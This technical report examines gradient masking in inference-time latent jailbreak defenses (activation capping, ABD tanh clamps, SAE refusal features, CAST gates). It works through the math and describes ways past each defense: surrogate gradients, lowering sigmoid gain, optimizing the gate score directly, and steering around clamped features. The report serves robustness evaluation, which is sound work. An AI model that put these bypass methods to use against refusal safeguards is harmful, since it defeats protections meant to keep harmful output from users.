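# Gradient masking by clamps, thresholds and projections in inference-time latent defenses

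## Defenses that edit a model's activations, and the gradient attacks that test them

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful material. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the material anyway. Latent defenses are one family of countermeasures, and they work at inference time, while the model is producing its answer. They read the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers, and change some of them so that the model refuses. They don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

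Researchers test latent defenses by attacking them, and many of these attacks use gradients, the derivatives that show which small change to the input would push the output where the attacker wants it. Several operations common in these defenses, such as clamping a value between two limits or switching on a correction above a threshold, have zero derivatives over much of their range. A gradient attack may then stall because it has no gradient to follow, and a table of results would look the same as if the defense were robust.

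### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. The model converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The activation, written h, is the vector at a given layer and token position, typically a few thousand numbers long.

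A direction is a vector v in activation space that is associated with some behavior. It is usually found by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave one candidate vector per layer and position, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on a further set of prompts. Adding that vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the activations' component along the vector, at every layer and position, made the models answer harmful requests.

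Both operations are still in use; *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies them to check that its refusal direction behaves as expected. Refusal may have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, though steering along them led to the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The calculus below is the same in either case.

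Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h' = h + λv, where λ sets the strength. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied seven jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions and measured the defense success rate (DSR), the share of attempts that the defense stops. Steering every prompt toward refusal raised the DSR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48 to 100 percent. It also cut the share of safe questions that the model answered from 92.4 to 4 percent, so a high DSR alone does not show that a defense is usable.

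Designers therefore look for ways to edit activations selectively. AlphaSteer itself learns a matrix that produces almost no correction on benign prompts. On the same model, it reached a DSR of about 92 percent and still answered 91.2 percent of the safe questions. Conditional steering acts as a gate, adding the vector only when a score passes a threshold. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) clamps activations along a direction that separates a model's default persona from other characters it can play.

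Attack papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the complement of the DSR. Both numbers depend on who or what judges an attempt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts a success in one of its tests only if the model outputs an exact target string, and in another if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. This alone means that rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

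### What an attack minimizes, and where the defense enters

An attacker wants an input x that makes the model give a forbidden answer. Nobody can differentiate "gives a forbidden answer", so the attack puts a number in its place, the loss L(x), which falls as success comes nearer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* uses

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where y is the opening of a compliant reply and p is the probability the model assigns to it. The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. Gradient descent then computes the gradient ∇L(x), moves x a little in the opposite direction, and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on images, also pulls x back into the permitted range after each move.

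Now insert a latent defense between two layers. Let F stand for everything from the input up to that point, so that h = F(x). Let g be the defense's operation, and let ℓ be everything after it, the loss included. The attacker faces

L(x) = ℓ(g(F(x))).

The Jacobian of an operation, J, is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, which the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves in this form,

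∇L(x) = J_F(x)ᵀ · J_g(h)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(g(h)).

The superscript ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. Read from right to left, the formula describes backpropagation, the procedure by which software computes gradients: start with the sensitivity of the loss to the edited activation, multiply by the Jacobian of g, then multiply by the Jacobian of the earlier layers. If h gathers the activations at all token positions of the layer, every route from input to output runs through g, and no gradient reaches the input without the middle factor. (A defense that edits a single position leaves the other positions alone, and gradients still flow through those.)

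Plain steering adds a constant term, λv, so J_g is the identity matrix and leaves the gradient in this product unchanged. Problems with the gradient arise when the steering is selective.

In a small example, a model doubles a two-number input x to get the activation h = 2x. The defense replaces h₁ with 3 whenever h₁ exceeds 3, and it always sets h₂ to 0. The edited activation is z = g(h), and the attacker tries to minimize the loss (z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)². At x = (4, 2.5), the activation is (8, 5), the defense changes it to (3, 0), and the loss is 4 + 1 = 5. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is (4, −2), so slightly lowering z₁ or raising z₂ would reduce the loss. But no small change in h changes z, so the Jacobian of g here is the 2 × 2 zero matrix, and the gradient at the input is 2 · 0 · (4, −2) = (0, 0). Gradient descent starting at this x therefore never moves.

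### Truthful and misleading zeros

The zero for x₂ in that gradient is accurate, because the defense discards h₂ and no change to x₂ can affect the output. The zero for x₁ is misleading. Lowering x₁ from 4 to 0.5 brings h₁ down to 1, where the cap no longer applies, and the loss drops from 5 to 1. The gradient at x₁ = 4 doesn't show this because a derivative describes only the immediate neighborhood of a point, and the loss doesn't change until x₁ falls below 1.5. An attacker who started at x₁ = 1 would find a gradient of 4 on that coordinate and reduce the loss by ordinary descent.

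Backpropagation returns 0 in both cases, so the gradient alone cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires making a finite change to the quantity in question or knowing how g works. The same is true of yes-or-no switches. The step function, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat on either side, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* calls such derivatives well-defined but uninformative.

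Whether a zero gradient is correct can also depend on what the test allows the attacker to do. If the attacker may move x₁ by at most 2, no permitted change takes it from 4 to below 1.5, so the zero for x₁ is correct for that test.

### Threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker, into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Attackers of image classifiers are often limited to changing each pixel by at most some small ε. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent limit, since the user can type nearly anything and doesn't need to be stealthy. If the gradient is zero because the loss really is flat, but only near the starting point, that flatness is therefore less useful for defending a chat model than for defending an image classifier.

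The kind of input matters as much, because gradient descent needs inputs that can change in small steps. Pixel values can, and so can embeddings, which an attacker who has the model can alter directly, even if no real text would produce the result. Text changes only by whole tokens, and no token is a small step from another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It uses a linear approximation of the loss to estimate how much each possible replacement would lower it, then runs the model on a sample of the promising ones and keeps the best. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes this estimation as using local information to guess the value of the loss at a far-away point.

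Text attacks can fail even when a model has no defense. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built test cases that were guaranteed to have a successful adversarial text, but the best text attacks of the time were too weak to find it. Image attacks on models that accept both text and images succeeded easily. GCG, a text attack published a month later, did much better. It made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output exact harmful strings in 88 percent of cases, and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 57 percent.

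*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the weights and internal states and can compute any gradient. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send queries and sees either the model's output scores or just the generated text. Blocked gradients hinder the white-box attacker, who relies on them, but not the black-box attacker. Evaluators normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, because designs leak and a defense that depends on secrecy then fails. This assumption is an old rule of cryptography known as Kerckhoffs' principle.

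A static test replays a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defense to optimize against the defended model. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses adaptively and got an ASR above 90 percent on most of them, although the originally reported figures were near zero for the majority. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) gives a recent example for latent defenses. JBShield flags a prompt when two scores computed from the model's activations both pass their thresholds, and its reported ASR was 0 percent in some settings. Derya and Sunar changed GCG's loss so that the attack also lowered one of those scores, and reached an average ASR of 46.2 percent across five configurations of Llama-3-8B.

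Adaptive attacks vary in how much effort goes into them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. A large gap between static and adaptive results also does not show that a defense masked gradients. A fixed list of prompts uses no gradients, and a defense can pass it simply because the list is old.

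### Gradient masking and its three constructed forms

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that build a model without useful gradients. One defense it discusses replaces a neural network with a classifier that looks up the nearest stored example. This leaves the attacker no gradient to follow, but inputs that fool a smooth version of the classifier often fool the real one too. In this report, gradient masking means that a defense gives an attacker no useful gradient although successful attacks exist. The existence of those attacks matters because masking can make optimization fail without shrinking the set of inputs that would succeed, as Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guide.

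*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls a gradient masked when its direction does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest successful attack, and lists masking among the most common reasons why a defense looks effective and later breaks. By this definition, even a large gradient is masked if it points the wrong way. The definition also makes masking a matter of degree, as does *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). A defense may hide most of the gradient, or hide it only for some inputs, as the cap did in the example above.

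Some models acquire masked gradients in training. In other cases the design itself makes masking unavoidable, and for these Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, coined the term obfuscated gradients. They examined nine image-classifier defenses accepted at one machine-learning conference, all claiming to withstand white-box attack. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. The paper sorts the causes into three types:

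- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. The defense contains a step with no derivative, or its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The defense alters the input or the network at random on each run, so the gradient from one run is a bad estimate of the average that the attacker needs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defense that feeds its output back into itself many times. If each of thirty passes halves the gradient, about a billionth of it is left at the end; if each pass doubles it, it grows a billionfold.

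Most operations in latent defenses fit the first type, shattered gradients, if they fit any. They fit it somewhat loosely, since the derivative of a cap, for example, exists almost everywhere and is correct. Athalye and colleagues allow for this by also counting a differentiable operation as shattered when following its gradient does not lead to a better attack overall. Their remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defense on the forward pass and differentiates a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. Using BPDA against a latent defense depends on finding an approximation whose slope resembles the operation's effect over finite distances, which differs between a clamp, a gate and a projection.

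## Clamps and caps on activations

A clamp has a flat region where its output stays constant as its input changes. How much gradient an attacker loses to this depends mostly on how much of the activation h the clamp covers. Activation capping covers the component of h along a single direction. Activation Boundary Defense squeezes each coordinate of h separately, and steering with a sparse autoencoder fixes the value of one feature that the autoencoder computes from h.

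### A floor along one direction

Lu and colleagues cap activations along the Assistant Axis, which they compute at each layer as the average activation in the model's usual persona minus the average when it fully plays other characters. Writing v for this axis, the capped activation is

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product, which equals the component of h along v when v has length 1, and τ is the cap. Despite its name, this cap is a floor. If the component is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change; otherwise, the formula raises the component to τ.

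The Jacobian follows from these two cases. Above the cap h' = h, so J is the identity matrix I and gradients pass unchanged. Below the cap,

h' = h − v(⟨h, v⟩ − τ) = h − vvᵀh + τv, so J = I − vvᵀ.

Multiplying a gradient by I − vvᵀ subtracts its component along v and leaves everything else. (At exactly τ the function has a kink and no derivative, and software uses one of the two matrices.)

All of this assumes that v has length 1. If its length were 2, vᵀv would be 4, and the formula would raise a low component well above the floor instead of to it. Anyone who reimplements the defense should check that v is normalized before interpreting the defense's gradients.

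An active cap removes the gradient's component along v, which is one direction among thousands. If the gradient pointed in a random direction in 5,000 dimensions, on average only 1/5,000 of its squared length would lie along v. The real share is probably larger, since persona jailbreaks work partly by moving the model along v. But even a gradient at 60 degrees to v, with a quarter of its squared length along v, would keep 87 percent of its length.

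The attacker also could not have used the deleted part of the gradient. Take a two-number activation h = (−1, 3), with v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The cap turns it into z = (2, 3). Suppose the attacker's loss is z₁² + (z₂ − 1)². Its gradient at z is (4, 4), which the Jacobian turns into (0, 4). Gradient descent lowers h₂ to 1, leaves h₁ unchanged and ends at a loss of 4. No other h gives a lower loss, because z₁ cannot fall below 2. The zero gradient for h₁ is therefore correct, and it holds for large steps as well as small ones, because the output is the same for every h₁ up to 2.

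The same zero gradient would mislead an attacker who wanted z₁ to be large. With a loss of (z₁ − 5)² + (z₂ − 1)², raising h₁ from −1 to 5 would reduce the first term to 0, but the gradient for h₁ is 0 until h₁ passes 2. On the Assistant Axis, this attacker would be trying to make the model more like its usual self, which persona jailbreaks rarely do.

How often the cap is active depends on τ. Lu and colleagues measured the component along v in 912,000 samples, in which the models either answered as themselves or played characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as values of τ. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities, and it lies close to the average for the model's ordinary responses. With τ there, the cap probably acts on many harmless responses too, perhaps half of them if the components are spread evenly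 around that average, although Anthropic's summary describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. The v component is therefore probably missing from an attacker's gradient at many token positions from the start.

Lu and colleagues needed to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect. After trying ranges of different widths and depths, they settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and they capped the activations at every token. Each layer has its own axis, and the layers between caps can write new values along it, which the next cap resets. Each active cap removes at most one dimension of the gradient at each token position, so Llama's sixteen caps remove at most sixteen out of thousands. If a gradient attack fails against a model capped this way, missing gradients are probably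 not the reason.

### Squeezing coordinates with tanh

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) covers far more of the activation. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, compared the activations of some 32,500 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B. Plain harmful prompts formed a cluster, and jailbreak prompts landed outside it, with the largest shifts in the low and middle layers. ABD pulls activations back toward the cluster by replacing a coordinate x of h with

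x' = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ,

where μ is the mean of the coordinates at that layer. The function tanh is S-shaped: it rises from −1 to 1, steeply around 0 and hardly at all toward the ends. So α sets how far x' can stray from μ, and β sets how soon the curve flattens out. The slope is

dx'/dx = αβ · sech²(β(x − μ)),

where sech² is the same as 1 − tanh². It equals 1 at the mean and shrinks exponentially with distance. As an example, take α = 2 and β = 0.5. Far from the mean, each further unit of distance then divides the slope by about 2.7.

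| Distance of x from μ | Distance of x' from μ | Slope, one layer | Slope, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.9998 | 0.00018 | 0.00000003 |

The last column multiplies the slopes of two clamped layers, assuming that the layers in between return the coordinate to its original distance from the mean. If the coordinate instead reached the second clamp where the first had left it, about 2 from the mean, the second slope would be 0.42 and the product in the bottom row about 0.00008. The column also counts only the direct path from the coordinate at one clamp to the same coordinate at the next, but gradient can take other paths because the layers in between mix coordinates. The product is still a fair guide to how quickly saturation compounds.

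How well these small slopes predict changes in x' depends on which direction the attacker wants to move. At a distance of 10, moving further out barely changes x', which is already within 0.0002 of its limit. But moving x from 10 in to 1.1 lowers x' by 1, while the slope at 10 predicts a change of 0.0016, about 600 times too small. A cap along one direction hides nothing from an attacker who wants a lower component, but a saturated tanh hides the effect of every move back toward the mean.

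A small gradient can still be useful to an attacker. GCG ranks token replacements by their gradients, and many image attacks keep only the gradient's sign. Shrinking the whole gradient by a common factor changes neither the ranking nor the sign. The attack suffers when the slope differs across coordinates. A coordinate at distance 1 from the mean passes on more than 4,000 times as much of its gradient as one at distance 10, so almost all the gradient the attacker receives comes from coordinates near the mean. According to Gao and colleagues, jailbreaks push activations outward, so the attacker most needs gradients from the outlying coordinates.

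ABD can leave some gradient paths intact. Its third setting, k, is the share of coordinates that it edits. The Jacobian is diagonal, with tanh slopes for the edited coordinates and ones for the rest. Gao and colleagues also define an activation as the vector at the prompt's last token. If an implementation squeezes only that vector, gradients still flow through the earlier positions. Masking is most severe when k is near 1 and the clamp covers every position.

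The clamp is meant to leave ordinary coordinates alone, and Gao and colleagues write that x' ≈ x close to the mean. The slope at the mean is αβ, so this is true in relative terms only if αβ ≈ 1. Their search for good settings starts from α = 1 and β = 0.5, where the slope is 0.5 and a coordinate 0.2 above the mean comes out 0.1 above it. The absolute difference is tiny, but the clamp has halved both the deviation and the gradient, and a second such layer halves them again. Gao and colleagues also write that a larger β widens the region that the clamp barely changes. This is true while αβ is below 1, but above that, raising β makes the clamp exaggerate small deviations.

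How many real coordinates lie in the flat part depends on β times their standard deviation, which can differ between layers. Gao and colleagues found that the coordinates at each layer roughly follow a normal distribution. If its standard deviation were 1, about 95 percent of coordinates would lie within 2 of the mean, where the slope in the example is still at least 0.42. If the standard deviation were 10, about 69 percent would have slopes below 0.07.

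An automated search picks the layers and tunes α, β and k. It starts with layers 2 and 12, and the layers it chose include 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its objective favors a high DSR and a small number of edited layers. The objective doesn't account for gradients, so the search could end at a heavily saturated setting as easily as at a mild one.

### Two image defenses that relied on saturation

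A function is saturated when its input lies in its flat part. In two well-documented cases, defenses for image classifiers looked strong because of saturation.

The better known defense is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others proposed and which changes how a classifier is trained. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logits are first divided by a temperature T, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the procedure. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at T = 1.

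During training, the second network's logits are divided by T, so it learns logits about T times larger in order to produce confident answers. The logits stay that large at test time, when the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

A two-class example shows what this does to the gradient. Let g be the gap between the two logits. The probability of the leading class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and its slope with respect to g is p(1 − p). At g = 1 the slope is about 0.2. At g = 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. Dividing this gap by 100 before computing p makes the slope with respect to g about 0.002, which is small but usable. The division never changes which class has the larger logit, so an input that fools the rescaled network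 also fools the original.

That is essentially how Carlini and Wagner broke the defense. At T = 100, distillation had cut the success rate of Papernot's attack to 0.45 percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T while computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4 percent of images, changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86 percent of the time on a network without the defense.

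The other way around the softmax is to attack the logits, which come before the saturated step. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, list this as the known bypass for distillation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that attacks with a numerically stable objective succeeded on every distilled network tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation did add a little real robustness, raising the average-case distance an attack had to move an MNIST image from 1.76 to 2.2.

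Using logits is not enough to defeat distillation. Papernot's original attack took gradients at the logits and still failed. It gave equal weight to every change in a logit, including changes to classes with almost zero probability, and distillation magnified those irrelevant changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also reports that dividing the logits by T did not help the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the gradient's sign. This result remains unexplained. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), a revised version of distillation by some of its original designers was less prone to gradient masking.

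The second case is closer to ABD because the saturation was inside the network. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed each unit toward the flat part of its response curve. They took the idea from nerve cells, whose switch-like responses might stop small disturbances from spreading. One of their networks used sigmoid units, which have the same S shape as tanh. It correctly classified 94.4 percent of MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 0 percent for an ordinary network.

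Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a network in the same way and found that more than 98 percent of its gradient entries were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 percent of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged and the network kept its answers. On the remaining images, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time.

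To restore the gradients, Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain (steepness) of the sigmoids while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. Accuracy under attack fell from 96.6 to 1.7 percent. A similar rescaling reduced the accuracy of a network with a different kind of unit from 98.0 to 8.4 percent. Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, and they acknowledge that the original networks might have differed from theirs. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) tries to build a better defense on the same idea, but accepts that restoring the gradients was enough to defeat the original one.

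β acts as the gain in ABD. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the slope at distance 10 from 0.00018 to 0.08, but it also moves x' from 2 to 0.9 above the mean. When Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain, it changed little of what their network computed, because the units sat near 0 or 1 either way. In ABD, lowering β changes x', so the lower value is safe only on the backward pass, as a surrogate gradient.

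Rounding can also affect a tanh clamp. Software commonly computes the slope as 1 − tanh², using the stored value of tanh. With β = 0.5, that value rounds to exactly 1 at a distance of about 18 in 32-bit arithmetic, and at about 7 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models run in. In bfloat16, the slope of 0.00018 at distance 10 would therefore become 0, and rescaling could not recover it. Running the attack in higher precision is an easy first check.

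The softmax at the end of a language model is less of a concern than a tanh in the middle because, unlike the tanh, it is usually followed by a logarithm that undoes its saturation. Jailbreak attacks usually minimize −log p(y | x), and the slope of −log p with respect to the target token's own logit is p − 1. When the target is very unlikely, this slope is close to −1, its largest possible magnitude, provided the software computes the softmax and logarithm together.

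### Fixing a sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h approximately:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Each dⱼ is the direction that feature j contributes, and b is a constant vector. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the sixth layer of Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. It has 24,576 features, eight for each of the 3,072 numbers in h, and keeps only 32 active at a time.

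To find a feature for refusal, O'Brien and colleagues recorded the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens while the model refused a single harmful request. They raised each in turn on 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most. The defense replaces whatever value the encoder computes for this feature, i, with a constant c, which was 10 or 12 in the main tests.

The Jacobian of the clamp alone is the identity matrix with the i-th diagonal entry set to zero, so all other features keep their slope of 1. The zero is accurate because the clamp is always on, and no value of zᵢ can affect the layers after it.

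How much gradient gets through the whole operation depends on what the defense does with the reconstruction error h − ĥ, the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild. If the defense drops the error, the rest of the model receives only the rebuilt activation. The gradient must then pass through the 32 active features, so it keeps at most 32 of its 3,072 dimensions, or 31 if the clamped feature was one of them. Nearly all of this loss comes from the SAE and would occur without a clamp. The reduced gradient is accurate for small changes, because anything the active features miss has no effect on the rest of the model. A larger change can bring a new feature into the top 32, which is a threshold effect.

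O'Brien and colleagues added the error back in their main experiments. The result then simplifies, because everything in the reconstruction except feature i cancels:

h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

While feature i is off, zᵢ is 0 and stays 0 under small changes in h, so the clamp is plain steering with strength c and its Jacobian is the identity. When the feature is on, zᵢ depends on h through the encoder's weights for that feature, wᵢ. The Jacobian is then I − dᵢwᵢᵀ, which removes at most one dimension, much like the cap along the Assistant Axis.

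The formula also shows a way past the clamp. Suppose dᵢ has length 1, c is 10, and h has no component along dᵢ, so h' has a component of 10. If the attacker can push h by 6 in the opposite direction while the feature stays off, the component of h' drops to 4. This works because the clamp fixes only the feature's value in the list, not the activation's component along dᵢ. A gradient attack can find this route because the gradient along it is intact.

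Some programs may compute the error once and treat it as a constant during backpropagation. The computed gradient would then be nonzero in at most 32 dimensions of h, even though the real model would respond to changes in all of them. The zeros in the other dimensions would come from the test software rather than the defense, so the same defense could look much harder to attack in one implementation than in another.

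O'Brien and colleagues tested their clamp against GCG, but they generated the prompts with steering switched off. The clamp therefore did not affect the gradients used to produce the attacks, so gradient masking cannot explain the low success rates they report. The test also does not show how well the defense would resist attacks generated against the steered model.

### When a clamp can mask

| Operation | Gradient lost at an edited position | When the lost part would have helped the attacker |
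|---|---|---|
| Cap along one direction | At most one dimension per capped layer | Raising the component above τ would help |
| tanh on coordinates (ABD) | Most of the gradient on each saturated coordinate | Moving those coordinates back toward the mean would help |
| SAE feature fixed, error added back | At most one dimension | Rarely; switching the feature off can open a new route |
| SAE feature fixed, error dropped | All but 32 dimensions or fewer | A larger change would activate other features |
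| SAE feature fixed, error treated as constant | All but 32 dimensions or fewer | Almost any change that acts through the error would help |

Only the tanh clamp and the last two SAE variants can remove gradient from an attack on a large scale. An evaluator can tell which SAE variant is in use by reading the code. The formula for ABD's tanh clamp isn't enough to tell whether it masks gradients, because the same function passes nearly all of the gradient at one setting and almost none at another. The evaluator therefore has to record the slopes at the tuned values of α, β and k, on prompts like those the attack will try, including at the outlying activations that jailbreaks produce.

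## Thresholds that switch a defense on or off

A gate switches a defense fully on or off when its score crosses a threshold. Until then, small changes to the input don't affect the gate, so its slope is zero, whereas a saturated tanh clamp still has a slope, however small.

Designers use gates to keep a defense from affecting harmless prompts. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues tested a refusal vector on the model Hermes 2 Pro with and without a gate. When they added the vector on every prompt, the model refused 98 percent of harmful prompts but also 91.8 percent of harmless ones. When a gate added it only for prompts that looked harmful, the model refused 83.3 percent of harmful prompts and 2.4 percent of harmless ones.

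### The gate in Conditional Activation Steering

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses a condition vector, c, to identify a type of prompt and a refusal vector, v, to make the model refuse. To find c for harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens. They used the first principal component of these averages, the direction along which they vary most, as c. They found v in a similar way, from 100 instructions followed by typical refusals or compliant openings.

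The gate works in four steps:

1. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass. At one chosen layer, the defense projects the activation h onto c, which gives p = c(c·h)/(c·c).
2. The defense computes the cosine similarity between h and its projection, s = (h·p)/(|h||p|).
3. A step function turns the score s into a yes or no: f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise. At some layers the comparison runs the other way.
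4. If f(s) = 1, the defense adds the refusal vector on every later pass, as the model writes its answer: h' = h + f(s)·α·v, where α sets the strength.

A search over layers, thresholds and comparison directions finds the combination that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, the result was layer 7 with a reversed comparison, so the gate opens when s is below 0.048.

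Since p lies on the line through c, the score s is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. An activation scores 1 if it points along c or in exactly the opposite direction. (In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh to the projection first, which changes little as long as its entries are small.) A score below 0.048 means that h is within about 2.8 degrees of perpendicular to c, so a turn of at most 2.8 degrees in the right direction closes the gate. This is a short distance in activation space, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find a prompt that causes the turn.

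The defense runs its check once, on the prompt alone, and an attack has to do the same. Attack software usually runs the prompt and the target reply together in a single pass. If it treats that combined pass as the defense's first pass, the reply's text can influence the score and the refusal vector may never enter the loss, so the attack would be optimizing against a different defense or an undefended model. A faithful test computes s from the prompt alone and adds αv wherever the deployed defense would.

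### What the derivative leaves out

Let L_on(x) be the attacker's loss with the refusal vector added and L_off(x) the loss without it. Since f is always 0 or 1, the loss of the defended model is

L(x) = f(s)·L_on(x) + (1 − f(s))·L_off(x),

where s depends on x. The product rule gives

∇L = f·∇L_on + (1 − f)·∇L_off + (L_on − L_off)·f′(s)·∇s.

The gradient reaches the input along two paths. The first runs through the activations, steered or not, and produces the terms with ∇L_on and ∇L_off. This path still carries a gradient when the defense steers, because gradients pass unchanged through the addition of a fixed vector. The second runs through the decision to steer and produces the term with f′(s). Because f is a step function, f′(s) is zero on both sides of θ and undefined at θ. In software, a comparison such as s > θ returns true or false, and backpropagation stops there.

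The missing term contains the factor L_on − L_off, which is what the attacker would gain by closing the gate, so a more effective refusal vector makes the missing term larger.

In a toy example, the input is a single number x that serves as its own score. The threshold θ is 0.5, and the loss is 5 when the gate is on and 1 when it is off.

| x | Gate | Loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | on | 5 | 0 |
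| 0.51 | on | 5 | 0 |
| 0.49 | off | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | off | 1 | 0 |

The zero derivatives in the lower half of the table are accurate, since the attacker has nothing left to gain there. Those in the upper half are misleading. At x = 0.51, changing x by 0.02 removes four fifths of the loss, yet the derivative is zero. A capped coordinate has a useful slope on the far side of the cap, so an attacker who starts there can descend, but the gate has no useful slope anywhere. Starting from many random points can still work, but only because some of them are already on the side of the threshold where the attack succeeds.

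In a real model the gradient is rarely zero, and this makes the problem harder to notice. Add a second input, x₂, that affects the loss without affecting the gate:

L = 1 + 4f(x₁) + x₂².

At (0.9, 1) the loss is 6 and the gradient is (0, 2). Gradient descent moves x₂ to 0, the loss falls to 5, and the attack converges. The log records a nonzero gradient and a falling loss, but the attack misses the minimum of 1 because x₁ never moves. An evaluator who looks only for vanishing gradients would detect a fully saturated clamp but miss the problem with this gate. Recording the score s during the attack is more informative. If s drifts in no consistent direction while the loss levels off, the attack has probably been working along one path only.

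The attack can still succeed without a gradient through the decision path. The attacker can leave the gate open and look for an input on which the model complies despite the refusal vector, and ∇L_on points toward such inputs. Steps along this gradient may also carry s across the threshold by accident, in either direction. GCG also runs the real model on its shortlisted token replacements, so if one of them closes the gate, the measured loss will drop, even though the gradient that produced the shortlist didn't account for the gate.

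An attacker who knows the defense can also bypass the step by using the score it is applied to, which is smooth. For CAST's score, the gradient with respect to h has length √(1 − s²)/|h|, which is almost at its maximum when s = 0.048. Adding s to the attacker's loss therefore provides a strong signal, and Derya and Sunar did much the same with one of JBShield's scores. Alternatively, the attacker can replace the step with a sigmoid on the backward pass. Some defenses avoid the jump by letting the correction grow from zero at the threshold. ASTRA, a defense for models that accept images, does this with a rectified projection.

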